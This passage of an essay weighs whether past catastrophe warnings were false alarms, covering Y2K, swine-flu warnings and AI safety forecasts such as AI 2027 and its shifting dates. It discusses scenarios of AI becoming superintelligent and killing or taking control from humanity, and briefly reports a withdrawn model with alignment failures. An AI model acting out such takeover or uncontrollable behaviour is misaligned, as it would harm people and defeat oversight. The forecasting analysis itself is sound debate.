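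Each threshold is the cost of a measure divided by the loss it would prevent. A false warning at level 1 costs only $1 billion, and officials can start testing waste water without persuading anyone to close schools. An expert who sees a 2% chance can report it without demanding emergency measures or claiming that a pandemic is coming.

Agreeing the responses in advance also lets critics challenge the cost figures before anyone's reputation depends on a particular warning. When the level rises, officials can say they are following a published plan, which should make it harder to blame one person if nothing happens.

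*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* similarly suggests presenting volcano alerts as signs of raised risk instead of predictions of an eruption. It compares them to fire-danger ratings. Few people would call a "high danger" rating a false alarm just because no forest burned that day.

The public may treat the lowest alert level as an all-clear, as students did with yellow alarms in the chemical-plant experiment. A level that stays high for years without visible action may come to mean nothing. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing what they have done at each level and what evidence would make them raise or lower the level.

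The hardest part is choosing what evidence should trigger a higher alert level. Rising infections can serve for a natural pandemic, but an attacker could release an engineered pathogen with no visible build-up, and a nuclear war could begin within minutes of a false radar signal. Governments can't wait for a higher alert level in such cases, so they need to take the cheaper precautions permanently because the risk is always present.

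## Were past warnings of catastrophe false alarms?

People who doubt warnings about AI or climate change often point to earlier predictions of disaster that did not come true. Those warnings were false alarms in the sense used so far, because the disasters did not happen. But people may still have been right to give them, either because the disaster was unlikely but terrible, or because others listened and prevented it.

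### A test for warnings that did not come true

Four questions help to separate a mistaken warning from a reasonable one.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Did the warner name a definite event and a date? | Without both, nobody can say that the warning failed |
| Did she state a probability? | A quiet outcome counts heavily against "90%" and hardly at all against "5%" |
| Has the date passed? | If not, the warning is still open |
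| Could people's response have prevented the event? | If so, the quiet outcome may be a success |

A warning has clearly failed if the warner said a specific event was very likely by a certain date, the date passed without it, and nobody did anything that could have prevented it. Few famous warnings meet all these conditions. That is not always to the warner's credit, because a warning with no date or probability can't be shown to be wrong. Someone who gives only such warnings deserves less trust than a forecaster who has made many dated predictions and missed some of them.

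### What a quiet outcome proves

Suppose someone warns of a 5% chance of disaster in each of ten separate trials, such as ten launches of a new kind of rocket, and all ten pass without disaster. The chance of this was 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, if she was right about the risk, and 100% if there was no danger. The last column of the table shows how far someone who began with 50% confidence in her should lower it.

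| Record | Chance of this record if the warner was right | Confidence in her afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One quiet trial, given a 5% chance of disaster | 95% | 49% |
| Ten quiet trials, each given 5% | 60% | 37% |
| Fifty quiet trials, each given 5% | 8% | 7% |
| One quiet trial, given 90% | 10% | 9% |

If someone repeatedly warns of a 5% chance of catastrophe, it takes about 45 warnings with no catastrophe to damage their credibility as much as a single 90% warning with no catastrophe. A few uneventful outcomes are therefore barely a test of someone who gives 5% warnings.

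The calculation changes if people acted on the warning. Suppose the warner put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, and people then took precautions that cut it to 9%. If she was right, there was a 91% chance of no catastrophe after the precautions, so confidence in her should fall only from 50% to 48% if none occurs. But it is hard to find out whether the precautions reduced the risk that much.

The historical record alone can't show that extinction warnings were worthless, because survivors would see only apparent false alarms even if the warnings were good. Suppose 200 planets each receive one such warning. On 100 of them the danger is real and has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and on the other 100 it is imaginary. Everyone dies on about 50 planets, and historians on the remaining 150 all find that their planet's warning looks like a false alarm.

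Survival is still some evidence that a warning was baseless. Of the 150 surviving planets, 100 never faced a real danger, so a historian who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on should raise the chance that the warning was baseless from 50% to 67%. Some philosophers dispute even this, because no historian could have observed that her own planet hadn't survived.

### The year-2000 problem

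The year-2000 warnings came with an exact date but seldom a probability, and the events they described ranged from wrong bills to failing power grids and accidental missile launches. Few serious failures followed. In one, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results on a test for Down's syndrome.

People had also done a great deal to prevent failures. Programmers had worked on the Y2K problem for over a decade before the public heard much about it, and by most estimates governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars. A United Nations centre tracked how ready each country was. The United States and Russia worked together to prevent a computer fault in either country's early-warning system from starting an accidental nuclear war. By late 1999 governments were fairly confident that no disaster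 would happen, so the experts' last forecasts were much better than people remember.

The best argument that the Y2K danger was exaggerated is that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less on preparation than the United States or Britain, yet had few serious problems. Many small firms that waited to see what broke also fared well. If unrepaired computers had threatened civilisation, these countries and firms should have suffered badly.

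Comparing countries that spent heavily on repairs with countries that spent little can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. Software companies sent corrected versions of their products to customers everywhere, so countries that spent little still benefited. Countries that started late could copy methods others had tested, and some relied less on computers. The comparison does suggest that many of the later repairs were unnecessary, and that staff could have fixed many faults cheaply after they appeared.

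The Y2K fault was real and the repairs prevented at least some harm, but the predictions of general collapse would probably have been wrong even if the world had prepared much less. Programmers who warned of faulty payrolls, unlike preachers who warned of the end of civilisation, have a good claim to have helped bring about the quiet New Year.

### Two influenza warnings

In February 1976 a soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, from a new swine influenza virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The virus had infected more than 200 others on the base. Health officials said there was a strong possibility of a pandemic the following winter, but published no probability, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine before the government stopped the programme in December. By then doctors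 had linked the vaccine to Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, which affected about one extra person for every 100,000 vaccinated.

No pandemic came, and vaccination can't be the reason, because the virus had disappeared months before vaccination began in October. This makes 1976 a much clearer false alarm than the year-2000 problem, but it doesn't show that the experts misjudged the risk. If the true chance of a pandemic was 10%, there would be no pandemic nine times out of ten.

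The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reviewed the programme for the US health secretary in 1978. They criticised officials for trusting thin evidence too much, and for treating making the vaccine and giving it to everyone as a single decision. The government could have produced the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread. If the warning proved false, that would have cost much less and spared people the side effects.

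The 2009 warning was different because the pandemic did happen. A new H1N1 influenza virus spread around the world within months, and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in June. People remember the warning as a false alarm because the pandemic was less severe than feared. The British government published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, but fewer than 500 people in Britain died. Vaccines explain little of the difference, since most people who caught the virus did so before they could have been vaccinated. Later research estimated that the virus killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people worldwide in the first year.

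People who hear a worst-case figure without a probability will treat it as a forecast. In 2010, an independent review for the British government judged the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic proportionate. The World Health Organization's review committee, chaired by Fineberg, reported in 2011 that it had found no sign of the misconduct critics had alleged. But it criticised the organisation for lacking a good way to describe the pandemic's severity and for keeping its advisers' names secret. It also concluded that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic, and Covid-19 bore this out nine years later.

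### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

In December 2024 the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose told a panel of AI experts that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said that companies kept releasing AI systems without the world ending, and that people were starting to discount the predictions. The investor Sarah Guo, who was on the panel, claimed that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

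The following month, a writer who shares the advocates' concerns published a search for the failed predictions. On Guo's claim, the writer found plenty of fear but no credible prediction of extinction. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers in 1889 were angry about overhead wires that had electrocuted people. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists agreed that the collider was safe, while AI researchers have no such agreement about AI.

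The writer also asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe whose date had passed. Nobody produced one, though fewer than 10,000 people saw the request. The best-known warnings of 2023 gave no date for disaster. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton estimated that year that AI smarter than people was 5 to 20 years away, a range that runs until 2043. Many lists of false alarms include OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay the release of its GPT-2 model, but the company was worried about misinformation and similar misuse, not extinction.

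The search also found some weaker cases. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed strict rules for AI models trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, arguing that they could pose an existential risk if badly misaligned. Meta had already released a larger model that anyone could download, and no catastrophe followed. One campaign group reportedly claimed that any model above that size might quickly cause extinction and later removed the claim from its website, though the writer could not confirm this. A social-media account devoted to AI risk also drew complaints, including one from a researcher who thought it had made his paper sound like news of a real escape attempt.

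People can call for a precaution without predicting a catastrophe, just as lawmakers can require fire exits without predicting a fire. But if a threshold turns out to be far too low, the next proposal is harder to defend.

The search is weak evidence that no failed predictions exist. Most of the writer's followers probably shared the writer's views, and only a dated, specific and clearly wrong prediction would have counted, so vague warnings could not count as failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to predict that AI will kill everyone, thinks AI could improve itself to superintelligence at almost any time and refuses to give a date, so a year without catastrophe cannot prove him wrong. The writer acknowledged this problem and proposed that critics could fairly accuse the whole movement of crying wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared by about 2035.

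### *AI 2027* and its moving dates

One famous AI warning, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), does name a year. It describes in detail how AI might automate programming and then AI research in 2027, and so become superintelligent. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030. In the other, people slow down and keep control. Eli Lifland, a co-author, told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through.

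The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had some credibility as a forecaster. In 2021 he published a description of AI's next five years. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, someone who missed the date might take the description for a garbled but reasonable history. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so this is a friendly assessment.

The year 2027 was the mode of their forecast, not the median. It had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and they kept it after he changed his mind because rewriting a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists both men's median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the roughly 1.5-year shift they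 reported in April 2026.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | none recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

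In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his date was now around 2030. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, announced the news in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. In January a new forecasting model from the team led to a second wave of reports, including the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026). In Hungary, Qubit published *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* ("AI is not developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed", 2026).

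These reports compared the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with new dates of the early 2030s for automated programming and 2034 for superintelligence. The reports attributed the new dates to Kokotajlo, but the dates came from a model that used Lifland's assumptions. Comparing a most likely year with a median can make forecasters seem to have changed their minds when they haven't.

The reports were still right that the dates had moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. A quiet year should move a median somewhat later, but by less than this. The Irish Examiner also explained further down that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. The team conceded that it had not reported its medians very prominently. A title with a single year in it also made the misunderstanding likely,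 as "12 years left" did for the climate. According to a comment on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team wrote to each publication it had criticised, and the only one that replied denied making any mistake.

Three months later the dates moved earlier again. Lifland's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers went from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's moved by a similar amount. One reason the AI Futures Project gave was that the length of programming task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as it had thought. Another was that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was earning over $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by one new Anthropic model that he lowered his estimate of what full automation would require, from AI that can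 do three-year tasks to AI that can do one-year tasks.

Kokotajlo moved his median date 43 years earlier between 2018 and 2022, then postponed it by about four years, then moved it earlier again. This history doesn't fit the charge that the date always recedes. But the date has shifted by years within a few months, so it is far less precise than it sounds.

### How accurate has the scenario been?

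*AI 2027* contains many predictions that people can already check. The table gives some results from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The last row comes from the August update by Lifland and colleagues.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
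| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| AI assistants that run errands struggle to find users | Correct |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | At most about two months ahead |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |

In February they estimated, from the predictions they could measure, that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's speed. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%. For the later estimate they dropped some old predictions, including those for test scores in mid-2025, where the scenario had been much too fast. Dropping these predictions may account for part of the apparent improvement.

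The forecasters chose the measures and graded their own predictions, and they admit that some predictions were easy because they were already true when *AI 2027* came out. The results also cover only the early part of the scenario. Revenue and test scores provide some evidence of how fast AI is advancing, but almost no evidence about whether a superintelligent AI would kill people.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam gives reasons to expect slower progress. He compared forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. These data measure useful work better than a benchmark does, because real work is messier than a test, but they cover only a few months and leave out Anthropic, which had not published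 comparable data. Slower progress would also be a reason to expect the danger later rather than to dismiss it.

*AI 2027* is not yet a false alarm, because its dates have not passed. Even if 2027 ends without AGI, that would be limited evidence against its authors' forecasts. If one of them had given a 40% chance of AGI by then, the probability of this outcome would be 60% if the forecast was right and 100% if AGI was impossible. This is the same ratio as for the ten quiet trials at 5%.

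Since August the forecasts have also assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival won't count against the forecasts if governments or companies slow AI down. This condition is sensible because a warning can help cause a slowdown, but the condition could also excuse a mistaken forecast. To prevent this, the forecasters could state in advance what would count as a slowdown and how many months each kind would add.

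### The critics' best argument

Critics can make a strong case without pointing to a predicted date that has passed. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the usual story of AI catastrophe requires a chain of events, none of which has happened. AI must improve itself in an accelerating loop, become superintelligent and have lethal goals that nobody can correct. The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965. El Louadi found no example of it after sixty years of research and hundreds of billions of dollars in spending, and concluded that people should lower their estimate of the risk.

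The chain is a good reason for caution, because people can easily find each step plausible and overestimate the chance that all of them happen. Someone who gives each of three steps an even chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, should give the whole story a 12.5% chance, which would still be an enormous risk.

The sixty years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence. Good's argument was about machines that could design better machines, and no computer of 1975 or 2005 could do that, so years like those did not test it. Only the few years in which AI has been able to do useful research provide much evidence. The lack of a catastrophe is stronger evidence against anyone who gave high odds of disaster from an early system.

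Some of El Louadi's evidence is also already out of date. He wrote in November 2025 that people had originated every major advance in AI. Anthropic later reported that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research, which weakens the claim that AI contributes little. However, people supervised that work, and it was not the runaway loop that Good described. El Louadi also notes that yearly gains on one well-known test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But by then the best systems were close to the maximum score, so gains had to shrink.

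He also argued that ordinary techniques were steadily reducing failures of alignment. Zvi's *AI #188* reports that OpenAI withdrew a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in 2026 because of such failures. This confirms part of what safety advocates had warned of, since a leading company could not make its newest system behave reliably enough to release. It doesn't confirm that the system wanted power or could have taken it. The company also noticed the problem and held the model back, as people who expect AI to remain controllable would predict.

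Other critics focus on who benefits from the warnings. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by casting doubt on the harm their products caused. He argues that AI executives talk about future extinction to distract from discrimination and deepfakes. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new models, but none of them paused. Six months later the president of the European Commission was repeating the warnings of extinction, and soon afterwards she pushed to weaken the EU's AI law.

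That sequence fits his explanation but doesn't establish it, because many companies also lobbied against the law openly. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent distraction of this kind in their experiments, though they tested ordinary readers, not politicians. Some warners have also acted against their financial interest. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement barring him from criticising it, according to the Turkish news report *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* in Sözcü. A warner's motives are a reason to check her evidence more carefully, but they don't show whether the danger is real.

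Marcus believes that the United States built its AI policy and much of its economy around the expectation of imminent AGI, and that the people who shaped this view seldom heard from critics. If he is right, a mistaken forecast date can do damage even when the forecasters give a wide range around it, because officials act on the single year they remember.

### Claims that readers can check soon

Marcus also predicted that AGI will not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%, according to Sözcü, and the chance that the present course ends in catastrophe at about 70%. Even if the full 70% risk applied as soon as superintelligence arrived, the chance of a catastrophe by 2029 would be about 35%. His forecast could therefore still be reasonable if the decade ends without a catastrophe, but it would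 be harder to defend if superintelligence has not arrived by then.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* also predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks its claims as wrong, open or pending. The essay wrongly predicted that secret methods would give American companies a lasting lead, since Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. AI revenue was also well below its forecast. The scorecard leaves the AGI prediction open because AI had become good at programming but had not yet shown that it could carry out a whole research project alone.

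The most urgent warnings came in November 2026, after a report by METR led many forecasters to move their dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a prediction by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who called for a pause in development, that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks it is unlikely, but realistic, that humanity will lose control in 2027, and he worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year.

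Christiano named an event and a period in his warning, but "potentially" could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance. If no takeover has happened by November 2027, readers will need to know which he meant, and whether anyone paused, before they can say he was wrong.
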